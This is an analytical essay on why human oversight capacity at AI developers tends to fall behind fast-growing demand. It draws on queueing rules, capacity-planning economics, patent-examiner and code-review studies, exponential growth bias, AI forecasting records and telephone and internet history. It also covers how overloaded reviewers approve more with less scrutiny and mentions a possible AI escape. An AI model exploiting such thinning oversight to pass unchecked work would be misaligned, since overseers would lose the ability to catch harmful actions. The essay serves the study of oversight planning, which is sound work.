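Growth quickly uses up a team's spare capacity. When demand doubles every nine months, a reviewer who is busy 80 per cent of the time reaches 90 per cent in under seven weeks and 100 per cent in just under three months. If new capacity takes nine months to arrive and the developer orders it only at 90 per cent, the reviewer will be overloaded for about seven and a half months. To stay at or below 80 per cent, the developer would have to order when the reviewer was only 40 per cent busy, which would be hard to justify to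 anyone who looked only at current use.

### Why small specialist teams need more reserve

Larger teams can run closer to full, because a case only has to wait if everyone is busy at once. Telephone companies worked out how many operators they needed with a square-root rule, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang described in 1924:

N = R + β√R

R is the load, the number of people the work would keep constantly busy. If 32 cases arrive an hour and each takes half an hour, R is 16. N is the number of people to employ, and β sets how often cases may wait. With β at 1, roughly one case in four or five does. Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman found in *Dimensioning Large Call Centers* that approximations like this rule gave the best staffing level exactly or missed it by one person, for teams from very small to extremely large.

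| Load R | Reserve | Total staff | Reserve as share of load | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 16 | 4 | 20 | 25% | 80% |
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 10% | 91% |
| 400 | 20 | 420 | 5% | 95% |

Much AI oversight work needs specialists, since a biologist can't take over a cybersecurity case. One pooled team with a load of 16 needs 20 people, but four specialist teams with a load of 4 each need 24 in total. If a finance department asks every team to run at 90 per cent utilisation, the smallest teams will have long queues, and those teams may well handle the most dangerous capabilities.

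A team can lose its spare capacity without anyone noticing until the queue grows sharply. For example, a call centre that gets 1,599 calls an hour, each lasting three and three-quarter minutes on average, has enough work to keep 99.9 agents busy. With 100 agents, callers wait almost an hour on average. With 101, they wait about three minutes, and with 105, they wait 23 seconds.

As the load grows, the right reserve depends on what the team wants to keep constant. If the load quadruples from 16 to 64, the reserve has to double from 4 people to 8 to keep the same chance of waiting, according to *Economies of Scale*, a table of staffing formulas. Keeping utilisation at 80 per cent requires a reserve of 16 people. Leaving the reserve at 4 keeps the average wait the same for cases that have to wait, but a larger share of cases will have to wait.

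The square-root rule covers random variation around a known load, but misjudging growth is a much bigger problem. Under the rule, a team that expects a load of 100 would employ 110 people. If demand had doubled every six months instead of every nine, the load would be 141, and the 10 extra people would cover less than a quarter of the excess.

### How far ahead to build

Economists have studied how much spare capacity a firm should build. Manne (1961), in *Capacity Expansion and Probabilistic Growth*, considered facilities such as pipelines, steel plants and motorways, which cost less per unit of capacity when they are large. A firm that builds a large facility gets the lower unit cost but pays early for capacity that will sit idle at first.

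In the basic version of the model, demand grows by the same amount every year and the firm must always meet it. A plant of size x costs an amount proportional to x^a, where a is below 1 if large plants are cheaper per unit. With a discount rate of r, the firm should build enough each time to last t years, where

a = rt/(e^(rt) − 1)

If a is 0.7 and r is 10 per cent a year, t is a little under seven years. Manne then replaced steady growth with a random walk, in which demand drifts upward but can also fall, and added a penalty for unmet demand. If the firm must always meet demand, this uncertainty makes it worth building further ahead.

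The size discount matters little for reviewers, because a company can hire them one at a time at about the same cost each. So a is close to 1, and the formula gives no reason to hire years ahead. The reasons for keeping a reserve of reviewers have to be lead times and uncertainty instead. The discount matters more for a monitoring system or a test environment, which costs a lot to build and little to extend, so it makes sense to build one for a much larger load than today's. But tests go out of date as models improve, which limits how far ahead a developer should build them.

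Manne assumes that demand grows by the same amount each year, which also fits AI oversight poorly. *A Note on the Deterministic Capacity Problem* credits T. N. Srinivasan with extending the analysis to demand that grows by a constant percentage. If demand doubles every nine months and a developer expands at that interval, each expansion has to be twice as large as the one before. *Optimal Capacity Expansion under Uncertainty* (1987) adds lead times, sudden jumps in demand and cost overruns, all of which AI developers face.

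Firms can have good economic reasons to build less capacity. Pindyck's *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* finds that when a firm can't undo an investment and future demand is uncertain, its best capacity is much smaller than it would be if the investment were reversible. Waiting has value because the firm may learn that it doesn't need the extra capacity.

This argument is weaker for reviewers than for steel plants, because a company can move surplus reviewers to other work. In Pindyck's model, the firm also chooses capacity to maximise its own value. A steelmaker that runs short loses sales, but a shortage of reviewers at an AI developer may also harm people outside the company, so the capacity that is best for the company can be too small for everyone else.

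### When the shortfall appears as shallower review

An overloaded team may review each item less thoroughly instead of letting a queue build up. The best evidence of the effects comes from the US Patent Office. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) studied about 1.4 million applications handled by 9,000 examiners, filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012.

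The Patent Office gives examiners less time per application as they move up the pay scale. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, examiners had 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest. Each promotion cut the time by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. Supervisors assign applications within a field more or less at random, so Frakes and Wasserman could follow individual examiners through several promotions and see what changed when their hours fell.

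Examiners granted patents more often after each promotion. An examiner's grant rate at the highest grade was 18.6 percentage points above their rate at the lowest grade, or 10.3 points after allowing for years of experience. The average rate was 68 per cent. Examiners also relied less on rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because they require piecing together several earlier inventions. The share of earlier inventions cited by the examiner, a rough sign of how hard the examiner searched, fell as well.

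The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Some owners also applied for patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Among their inventions, those approved by US examiners at the highest grade were 7 percentage points less likely to be patented in both places. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the US office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at the lowest grade.

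Weaker supervision might explain some of the effect, because examiners promoted to the top grades can sign off on their own decisions. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that brought no new authority. Within a grade, grant rates eventually fell as examiners gained experience, then jumped again at the next promotion. That pattern fits a loss of time better than a gradual decline in effort.

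The law also requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it, so a shortage of time leads to more approvals. OpenAI's pause rule for serious alerts has the opposite default, but most oversight inside AI companies is probably more like the patent office, since an agent's work usually continues if nobody objects.

Recent studies of code review, where one programmer checks another's changes before they take effect, show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines, though the typical change was no larger. Changes also took 3.5 times as long to get a review, so longer waits coincided with shallower review. The rise in approvals followed each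 reviewer's experience rather than the date of the review, which counts against the explanation that the agents' code had improved.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company with a "2x" mandate for its software engineers. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated review replaced some of the human checking, growing from about 19 to 84 per cent of changes over the same period. Changes written by AI received about 9 per cent more human comments than others, which suggests that reviewers were not just approving them without scrutiny.

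Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor to open-source projects for AI research submitted 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines fell, including on code with no detectable AI involvement. The drop is consistent with reviewers spreading the same attention over more code, though comment counts are a weak measure of how carefully they read. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

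In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an hour spent on one case delays every other case in the queue. As the queue grows, a reviewer who wants to keep total losses down should skip more of the cases that look fairly safe and spend less time on the rest. So scrutiny falls when the team is busiest, even though every reviewer is behaving sensibly.

### Standards that drift to match capacity

Managers who wait for delays before adding staff will miss a shortfall of this kind. Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics (the study of organisations through simulated feedback loops), built a model in 1968 of a company that expands in exactly this way. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, sets out its equations. The company compares its current delivery delay with a target:

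pressure to expand = current delay / target delay

target delay = w × average past delay + (1 − w) × management's fixed target

The company orders more capacity when the pressure rises above 1, but it never calculates how much capacity future demand will require. The weight w sets how far the target follows past performance. If w is zero, the target never moves, and if w is 1, the company comes to regard its recent delays as normal.

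The rule works well enough with a fixed target and a single rise in demand. In Morecroft's simulation, orders jumped by 50 per cent in month 10, and by month 24 the company was filling all of them. Morecroft then set w to 1 and made managers slower to approve expansion. At the start, deliveries took four months, twice the target. Capacity grew for 18 months, then stalled and shrank, although the market had no limit. Slow deliveries had driven customers away, and the falling sales left less money for marketing. Morecroft chose these settings to show an extreme result, so the run shows only that decline is possible.

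Suppose a safety team aims to finish reviews in two days but takes four, and each quarter the target drifts halfway towards the actual delay. The target rises from 2 days to 3 and then 3.5, so the pressure to expand (the actual delay divided by the target) falls from 2 to 1.33 and then 1.14. If managers approve new staff only when the pressure is above 1.3, they stop hiring in the third quarter, although reviews still take four days.

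In Forrester's model, long delays eventually reduce the load because customers lose patience. AI agents keep producing work however slow the reviewers are, so an AI developer may not get that relief. And if reviewers respond by halving the time they spend on each case, the delay never rises, so the rule, which depends only on delay, triggers no extra capacity.

### Teams too busy to improve

A team that is short of capacity can work longer hours or find better ways of working. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines how companies choose between the two, using more than a dozen detailed case studies from industries including telecommunications, semiconductors, cars and oil.

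Working harder raises output immediately, but only while the extra effort lasts. Time spent on improvement raises the output of every later hour, but the gains take months for a simple process and can take years for a complex one. Managers under pressure therefore push for more output, and once people can't work any longer hours, they spend less time on maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises for a while because the process takes time to deteriorate. Then output falls, the pressure grows, and people cut improvement further. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap.

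Suppose a team of reviewers has 150 hours a week and spends 30 of them improving its filters and tools, which raises the output of each review hour by 3 per cent a month. Without this work, output per hour falls by 2 per cent a month because the models keep changing and the tools no longer fit. If the team drops the improvement work, it immediately does 25 per cent more reviewing, and the decision looks right for more than four months. After a year, though, the team does the equivalent of about 118 of its original review hours a week, compared with 171 if it had kept improving its filters and tools.

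Hiring can suffer in the same way, since experienced reviewers have to train the new ones. If each trainee takes a fifth of an experienced reviewer's time, a team of five that takes on five trainees loses a fifth of its capacity before it gains any. A team with a backlog will be tempted to put off taking on trainees, which lengthens the lead time just when demand is growing fastest.

Repenning and Sterman's evidence comes from case studies without a comparison group, so it is better at showing how the trap works than at showing how common it is. Some companies in their study escaped the trap by using the time they saved to make further improvements. Fast growth makes this harder, because new work quickly fills any hours that better tools free up. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, which gave its staff time to improve the review process without new work piling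 up.

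## Do planners misjudge growth or choose to build too little?

Most people who forecast by intuition underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, which is roughly the mistake the straight-line planner makes. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. Better forecasts would correct it, but a developer with perfect forecasts can still run short of reviewers if its managers decide that hiring enough would cost too much.

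### How badly people extrapolate growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of an exponentially growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one experiment, 90 per cent of participants gave answers below half the correct value, and two thirds were below a tenth of it.

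A simple formula fits these answers. If each value in the series is e^b times the one before, people continue it as though the growth factor were

α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone who sees a quantity double every month continues it as if it grew by about 15 per cent a month. After five months the quantity is 32 times as large, but this person expects it to have only doubled. Showing people a longer stretch of the series doesn't help, as Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978).

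*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people made much smaller errors when a growing series was inverted to show a shrinking quantity, and about a quarter of those who worked from numbers extrapolated correctly. A safety team could use this in its reports to management by showing reviewer time per case. If 150 reviewer hours a week have to cover 200 cases, then 400, then 800, the time per case falls from 45 minutes to about 22 and then 11.

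The coronavirus pandemic prompted more experiments. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 Swiss university students, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 infections. The researchers described the same growth in two ways and asked either how many people would be infected in 30 days or how long it would take for infections to reach a million.

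| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days to 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days to 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Asking for a date instead of a quantity almost removed the bias. Managers would therefore probably make better forecasts by asking "When will the review team reach capacity?" than "How many reviewers will we need next year?", although they still need the second answer to decide how many to hire.

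Warnings have a mixed record. Students in the Swiss experiment who knew that other people underestimate exponential growth still underestimated it drastically. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports more success with Americans in March 2020. Participants underestimated the growth in cases over the previous five days by 45.7 per cent, and a three-sentence warning partly corrected the error in a second group. In a third study, everyone learned that cases were doubling every three days. Participants who estimated the total in five steps of three days gave final figures 173 per cent higher than those who estimated only the total for day 15. Lammers and colleagues suspect that people were unusually ready to learn because the threat was personal.

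Graphs with a logarithmic scale, on which constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, also help with forecasting. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), estimates from logarithmic graphs were much more accurate than estimates from ordinary ones. In an experiment with 95 Lithuanian students, 96 per cent of those with a logarithmic graph chose the right future path, compared with 60 per cent of those with an ordinary graph. However, values were harder to read from the logarithmic graph. Only 42 per cent of the students who had it could read a value correctly, compared with 86 per cent of those with the ordinary graph.

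### Do experts make the same mistake?

That experiment (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023, *Is my visualization better than yours?*) compared computer science students with students of foreign languages. The computer scientists were more confident but no more accurate, though they learned faster. After two slides of instruction, their average forecast from an ordinary graph rose from 414 to 615, close to the correct 640, while the language students' average rose only from 282 to 406.

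Christandl and Fetchenhauer found in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (2009) that economic experts underestimate compound growth, though less than laypeople do, and that paying people for accuracy makes no difference. In one question, participants estimated the total growth over 25 years at 5 per cent a year. The correct answer was 238.64 per cent. Around 90 per cent of participants guessed too low, according to figures that *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again* quotes from the study.

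These results only partly apply to AI developers. Schonger and Sele asked their students not to use calculators, but capacity planners have spreadsheets. AI researchers also regularly look at logarithmic graphs of computing power and model performance. A company that buys chips because it expects exponential growth is unlikely to plan the staffing of its review teams by mental arithmetic.

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer) distinguishes arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual errors, which it can't. A spreadsheet will compound any growth rate correctly, but the planner still has to choose the rate and decide how long it will last. Expecting growth to slow is often sensible, because most exponential growth eventually levels off. At a developer, the error that matters is therefore more likely to be choosing too low a growth rate than compounding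 it incorrectly.

### Optimistic schedules and last year's budget

Planners can also misjudge how long it takes to add capacity. In one study in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students writing a final-year thesis to predict when they would finish. The students expected to need 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only about 30 per cent finished in the time they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they still predicted an average of only 48.6 days.

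Buehler and colleagues traced the error to how people plan. The students imagined how the work would go and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken them before. When they did recall a past delay, they dismissed it as a special case. They did not underestimate how long other people would take.

If hiring plans slip in the same proportion as the theses did, a nine-month lead time becomes almost 15 months. Suppose a team correctly expects demand to rise from 100 hours a week to 200 in nine months and orders 200 hours of capacity. If demand keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches about 311 hours by the time the new reviewers are working, and the team covers 64 per cent of it. Hiring managers differ from students writing theses, and a company that recruits constantly has plenty of past cases to consult, but a team that builds a new kind of monitor or recruits its first biosecurity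 reviewers does not.

Budgeting habits can cause a shortfall even when nobody makes a forecast. In the 1960s the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that government agencies and legislatures start from last year's budget and debate a small change, because nobody has time to reconsider everything. With Otto Davis and Michael Dempster, he fitted this idea to the budgets of 56 US agencies from 1947 to 1963. Most of the budgets fit well with a model in which an agency asks for a fixed multiple of last year's budget and Congress grants a fixed share of the request.

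This kind of budgeting falls far short when demand grows quickly. If demand doubles every nine months, a safety team that starts with enough staff and grows by 10 per cent a year can do 44 per cent of its work after one year and 19 per cent after two. If it grows by 50 per cent a year, it can do 60 per cent and then 35 per cent. Developers whose computing budgets triple or quadruple in a year clearly don't set their overall budgets like a 1950s government department. It is unclear whether they do so for small teams whose output is hard to measure, because they don't publish those budgets.

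### The record of AI forecasts

The most direct evidence on whether people misjudge AI progress comes from recorded forecasts. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

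Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On three tests of language models and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. The mathematics result, which came in July 2025, surprised both groups most. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they all resulted from the same improvement in language models.

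The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So the tournament results don't suggest that forecasters generally underestimate technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that continued the existing trend, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favored the formula.

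A later survey asked 421 people at the turn of 2025 to forecast AI progress over the following year. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were hardly sceptics. The table gives their median forecasts and the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
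| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on research and mathematics and overestimated progress on software problems. Their larger misses about AI itself were on cybersecurity and revenue, which matter more for oversight because cybersecurity ability affects which dangers a developer has to test for and revenue rises with use. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give real help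 to someone without expert training. A safety team could therefore have predicted most benchmark scores correctly and still had too few biologists.

Misjudged growth explains only about half of the revenue error. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated number for OpenAI; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters scaled up from the number they saw, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Growth of 3.4-fold from the correct starting point would have given roughly $22 billion, or 72 per cent of actual revenue, compared with 53 per cent for their forecast. In a fast-growing business, using a figure four months out of date can cause nearly as large an error as using the wrong growth rate. A developer knows its own revenue, but its safety team may well be planning from old figures on agent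 use.

These forecasters found the survey through a newsletter and posts on X. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, but they weren't planning safety staffing at a developer. Planners inside a company know which models are coming and how fast use is growing. No major developer appears to have published its past forecasts of oversight demand, so outsiders can't check whether that knowledge made the forecasts more accurate.

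### Choosing a shortfall

Suppose the forecasts were fine. A developer would still have to decide how much capacity to build for a demand it can't know exactly. Operations researchers have a standard rule for this, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. If a missing unit costs Cu and an idle unit costs Co, it pays to add another unit as long as

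Cu × P(demand exceeds capacity) > Co × P(demand does not exceed capacity)

The two sides are equal when the chance that capacity is sufficient reaches

Cu/(Cu + Co)

If lacking an hour of review is nine times as bad as having an idle one, the developer should build for the 90th percentile of its demand forecast, because 9/(9+1) = 0.9. Planning for the most likely demand would be a mistake even if the forecast were excellent.

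A developer pays for every hour of oversight capacity that sits idle, but much of the harm from a missing hour may fall on outsiders. Suppose a team forecasts next year's demand for oversight as a lognormal distribution, with a median of 200 hours a week and about a two-thirds chance of falling between 133 and 300. Suppose also that a missing hour does nine times as much damage as an idle hour costs, and that the developer bears some fraction of that damage.

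| Damage the developer bears | Cu/Co for the developer | Percentile it builds for | Capacity, hours a week | Chance of running short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 90th | 336 | 10% |
| One third | 3 | 75th | 263 | 25% |
| One ninth | 1 | 50th | 200 | 50% |
| One twenty-seventh | 1/3 | 25th | 152 | 75% |

A developer in the bottom row has too little oversight capacity in three years out of four, even though it forecasts demand correctly and minimises its own costs. If it makes the same choice every year, that choice causes a systematic lag.

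Managers may also set Cu too low without meaning to. Reviewers' salaries appear in the accounts every month, but a disaster they prevented is not recorded anywhere. Repenning and Sterman make this point in the title of their study of process improvement. A company that has never had a serious incident has little evidence for estimating Cu. If its managers set it too low, they would be choosing capacity deliberately, but using a mistaken estimate of harm.

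For simplicity, the rule assumes one chance to order, a known range of demand and harm that rises in proportion to the shortage. Real harm isn't proportional, since one missed escape could do more damage than a thousand missed minor violations. Idle reviewers can also improve filters or write new tests, so their idle time costs less than their salary. Both points favour building more capacity than the table gives.

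### What competition changes

Competition gives developers a reason to avoid anything that slows them down. Axios described American companies racing to get new models to market in July 2026. Anthropic has been unusually open about this pressure. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing for its share sale, the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but will carry out the rest of what it calls "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does the same. In the same filing, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and claims that it would lose to its rivals without such AI.

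This position makes sense as a coordination problem. Suppose a developer gains 3 in reduced risk from a one-month pause, but loses 1 if rivals pause too and 5 if they carry on and take its customers. Each developer then gains 2 from a joint pause and loses 2 by pausing alone. Even with a better forecast of oversight demand, none of them would pause, although all would prefer that everyone did.

Developers do risk losing sales. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent in three months, but Mowshowitz considers that a slowdown. He attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' models. If customers switch that quickly, releasing a model late is costly.

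But these figures also show that reviewers are cheap compared with delay. Revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter is about $1.3 billion a week, enough to pay about 2,600 reviewers for a year at an assumed $500,000 each. Even if a week's delay cost the company only 1 per cent of that week's revenue, the $13 million lost would pay for 26.

Competition discourages developers from waiting for oversight, but its effect on staffing depends on whether a developer would wait anyway. A company that holds back a release until testing is finished has a strong commercial reason to employ more testers than it expects to need, while one that releases on schedule regardless saves the salaries and loses nothing immediately. Developers are therefore most likely to deliberately build too little oversight where a shortage of reviewers doesn't delay anything, for instance in sampling internal agent traffic.

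Developers' statements about competition should be discounted somewhat. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every serious threat, including rivals, so a share filing will discuss competition at length. Anthropic's stated position is about the speed of development, not directly about how many reviewers it hires. Developers also sometimes slow down unilaterally, as Anthropic did in April and OpenAI did in August.

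### Telling error from choice

An outside observer can't tell from a shortage alone whether a developer misjudged growth or chose to build too little. The developer described earlier builds 152 hours because it bears little of the harm. Another developer takes the harm fully into account and plans for the 90th percentile of demand, but builds only about 151 hours because it believes median demand will be 90 hours instead of 200.

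Internal documents would be the most direct evidence of whether planners misjudged growth or managers chose to build too little. If managers received a forecast close to what happened and approved much less than it called for, they chose the shortfall. Rejected requests are also good evidence of such a choice, as with requests for the computing power OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. If the forecast was far too low and managers funded everything in it, the planners misjudged growth.

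Comparing a company's oversight forecasts with its other forecasts would also help. A planner who underestimates the growth of AI should underestimate it everywhere, and so order too few chips and expect too little revenue. A developer that is short of chips, sales engineers and reviewers in the same year has probably misjudged its growth. If it had bought the right number of chips and lacked only reviewers, misjudged growth would be a poor explanation for the shortage.

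A slowdown in growth would provide another test. If demand doubled every three years, the straight-line planner with a nine-month lead time would cover about 97 per cent of demand, compared with 75 per cent in the earlier example, so the mistake would almost stop mattering. A company that builds for the 25th percentile would still run short about three times in four, however slowly demand grew.

Staffing may also change when developers have learned nothing new about how much oversight they need. If a new law makes developers pay for more of the harm their agents do, and a company promptly doubles its review team, it could probably have foreseen the need earlier and had decided not to meet it. The response to an incident is harder to interpret, because an incident can both reveal work the company didn't know about and lead it to expect more harm from a shortage of reviewers. The rapid expansion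 of monitoring in the summer of 2026 is consistent with developers having misjudged growth or having chosen to build too little.

Misjudgment and choice are hardest to tell apart when people adjust a forecast to suit a decision. Researchers who study large public projects call it strategic misrepresentation when promoters deliberately give a low estimate because a realistic one would not win approval. A safety manager who expects to need 40 new reviewers may ask for 15, knowing that a request for 40 would fail. The documents would then show that the company forecast poorly but met its forecast in full. An auditor could detect this by asking the same planners for a private estimate that has no effect on their budget. If the private estimates are consistently higher than the official ones, the planners foresaw the growth, and the low forecasts were part of the choice to build too little.

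## What did telephone and internet forecasters get wrong?

Telephone companies have to order lines and exchanges before they know how many calls people will make. Unlike AI developers, the telephone, mobile and internet industries left forecasts that anyone can compare with the outcome, and some were too high while others were too low.

### New York runs short of telephone lines

In 1968 New York Telephone, one of the largest companies in the AT&T group that ran most American telephone service, held down spending on new equipment and maintenance because it expected the economy to slow, but business boomed. By 1969, Time magazine reported, heavy share trading had overloaded two exchanges in downtown Manhattan, and the advertising agency Benton & Bowles had spent five weeks with static, constant busy signals and dead lines. The agency ran a full-page newspaper advertisement listing the 801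 employees whom callers could not reach.

The company started a crash programme, raising annual maintenance spending from $293 million to $343 million and installing 33,000 telephones a month in the New York area, compared with 20,000 in 1967. According to a history sympathetic to Bell, quoted in *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History*, service recovered only after the company had added a great deal of equipment and rushed new staff through training. The history gives no date for the recovery. Other companies had trouble for longer. In November 1971 GTE, a separate telephone group, was still telling magazine readers that it had its hands full keeping up with demand, and it planned to spend more than $6 billion on its network over five years.

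Customers and regulators wanted compensation. New York City's consumer commissioner demanded a rate cut and a $100 million refund for subscribers. In Massachusetts, where service had also worsened, regulators postponed an 11 per cent rate increase.

New York Telephone misjudged the economy, so a better grasp of exponential growth would not have prevented its forecasting mistake. Time does not report what growth rate the company had planned for, so the size of the error is unknown. A strike also added to the company's problems, and holding down maintenance reduced what it got out of its existing equipment.

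Demand for telephone calls was growing slowly by the standards of AI. In the mid-1960s, Bell calls within the United States were rising by 15 per cent a year, according to Time's *Corporations*. At that rate, a network that is 90 per cent busy takes about nine months to fill up if the company adds no capacity. A review team whose work doubles every nine months would go from 90 per cent busy to full in six weeks.

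### Mobile phones and the McKinsey story

According to a much-repeated story, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect only about 900,000 mobile phones by 2000. Versions of the story differ. The So What? newsletter's *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* gives the figure as a worldwide forecast and cites McKinsey's website, though its headline refers to smartphones, which did not exist at the time. The author Salim Ismail, quoted on the site Quotewise, says that McKinsey predicted fewer than one million phones and advised AT&T to stay out of the business, and that the true number was 100 million.

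Ismail's figure of 100 million fits only the United States. The country had more than 13 million subscribers in late 1993 and more than 60 million in 1998, so the number grew by about 36 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 110 million in 2000. The newsletter's comparison, that 900,000 people were signing up every three days by the late 1990s, implies about 110 million new subscribers a year, which is plausible only for the world. If McKinsey did give the figure, it was too low by a factor of more than 100, whether it was for the United States or the world. But neither account reproduces McKinsey's report, so the number, the territory it covered and the accompanying advice all come from retellings.

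There is better evidence that the industry as a whole forecast badly. *Recapping 15 years of cellular history*, a 1998 account in the trade paper RCR Wireless News, says many early forecasts put the number of American cellular subscribers in 1990 below one million. The industry passed one million less than four years after its launch in October 1983. If the number then grew at a steady rate until 1993, it was about 3.6 million by late 1990.

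These forecasters assumed that only 1 or 2 per cent of people would ever want a mobile phone, which capped their forecasts no matter how carefully they worked out the growth rate. The assumption probably seemed reasonable when handsets were bulky and batteries poor. The newsletter attributes the later growth to lower prices, better technology and prepaid phones, none of which planners could have seen in the early sales figures.

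RCR Wireless News recalls that in 1993 industry watchers joked about how wrong the early forecasts had been while publishing new ones that were just as far off. Repeating a known mistake in the same direction suggests bias. But the paper was writing in hindsight, and a trade paper has little reason to recall forecasts that turned out right.

It is hard to establish how much harm these low forecasts did. AT&T had one of the country's leading mobile operators by 1998, so if McKinsey did deter it, the effect was not permanent. The industry also built capacity as customers arrived. RCR Wireless News reports that it grew from a few hundred cell sites to nearly 60,000, and from a handful of employees to nearly 120,000. An operator that can add capacity one site at a time suffers less from a low forecast than one that has to build a whole exchange.

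### Internet traffic and the 100-day doubling

In the late 1990s many people believed that internet traffic doubled every three or four months. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, found this claim in almost every discussion of internet traffic growth, including a book by Reed Hundt, a former head of the US communications regulator. He put the true growth rate at about 100 per cent a year. He and a colleague, K. G. Coffman, had reached the same figure in an earlier paper, *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, where they expected data traffic to overtake voice traffic in the United States around 2002.

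The table shows the estimates of traffic on the main American networks from Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*. The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from December 1996.

| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | With a doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
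| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3.0 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

The popular growth rate would have overstated traffic at the end of 2001 by a factor of roughly 7,000 to 12,000. Doubling every year from the same starting point gives 48,000 terabytes, which is within the estimated range for actual traffic.

The claim had once been true. Internet traffic rose from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 two years later, doubling about every 112 days. People kept quoting that rate after growth had slowed, and they had few figures to check it against. The US government's main research network, which had published traffic data, shut down in 1995, and the private companies that took over would not release theirs. Reliable growth figures took five years to emerge, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet.

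Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error sooner. Traffic that doubles every three months grows to about 16 million times its original level in six years. CAIDA worked out that such growth would have required 500 million people to use 1.5 megabits a second each, day and night. Most users at the time had 28-kilobit modems and were online for about an hour a day.

Some people repeated the claim even when they had better data. In March 2000 the head of the London Internet Exchange said that traffic there doubled every hundred days or so, while the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

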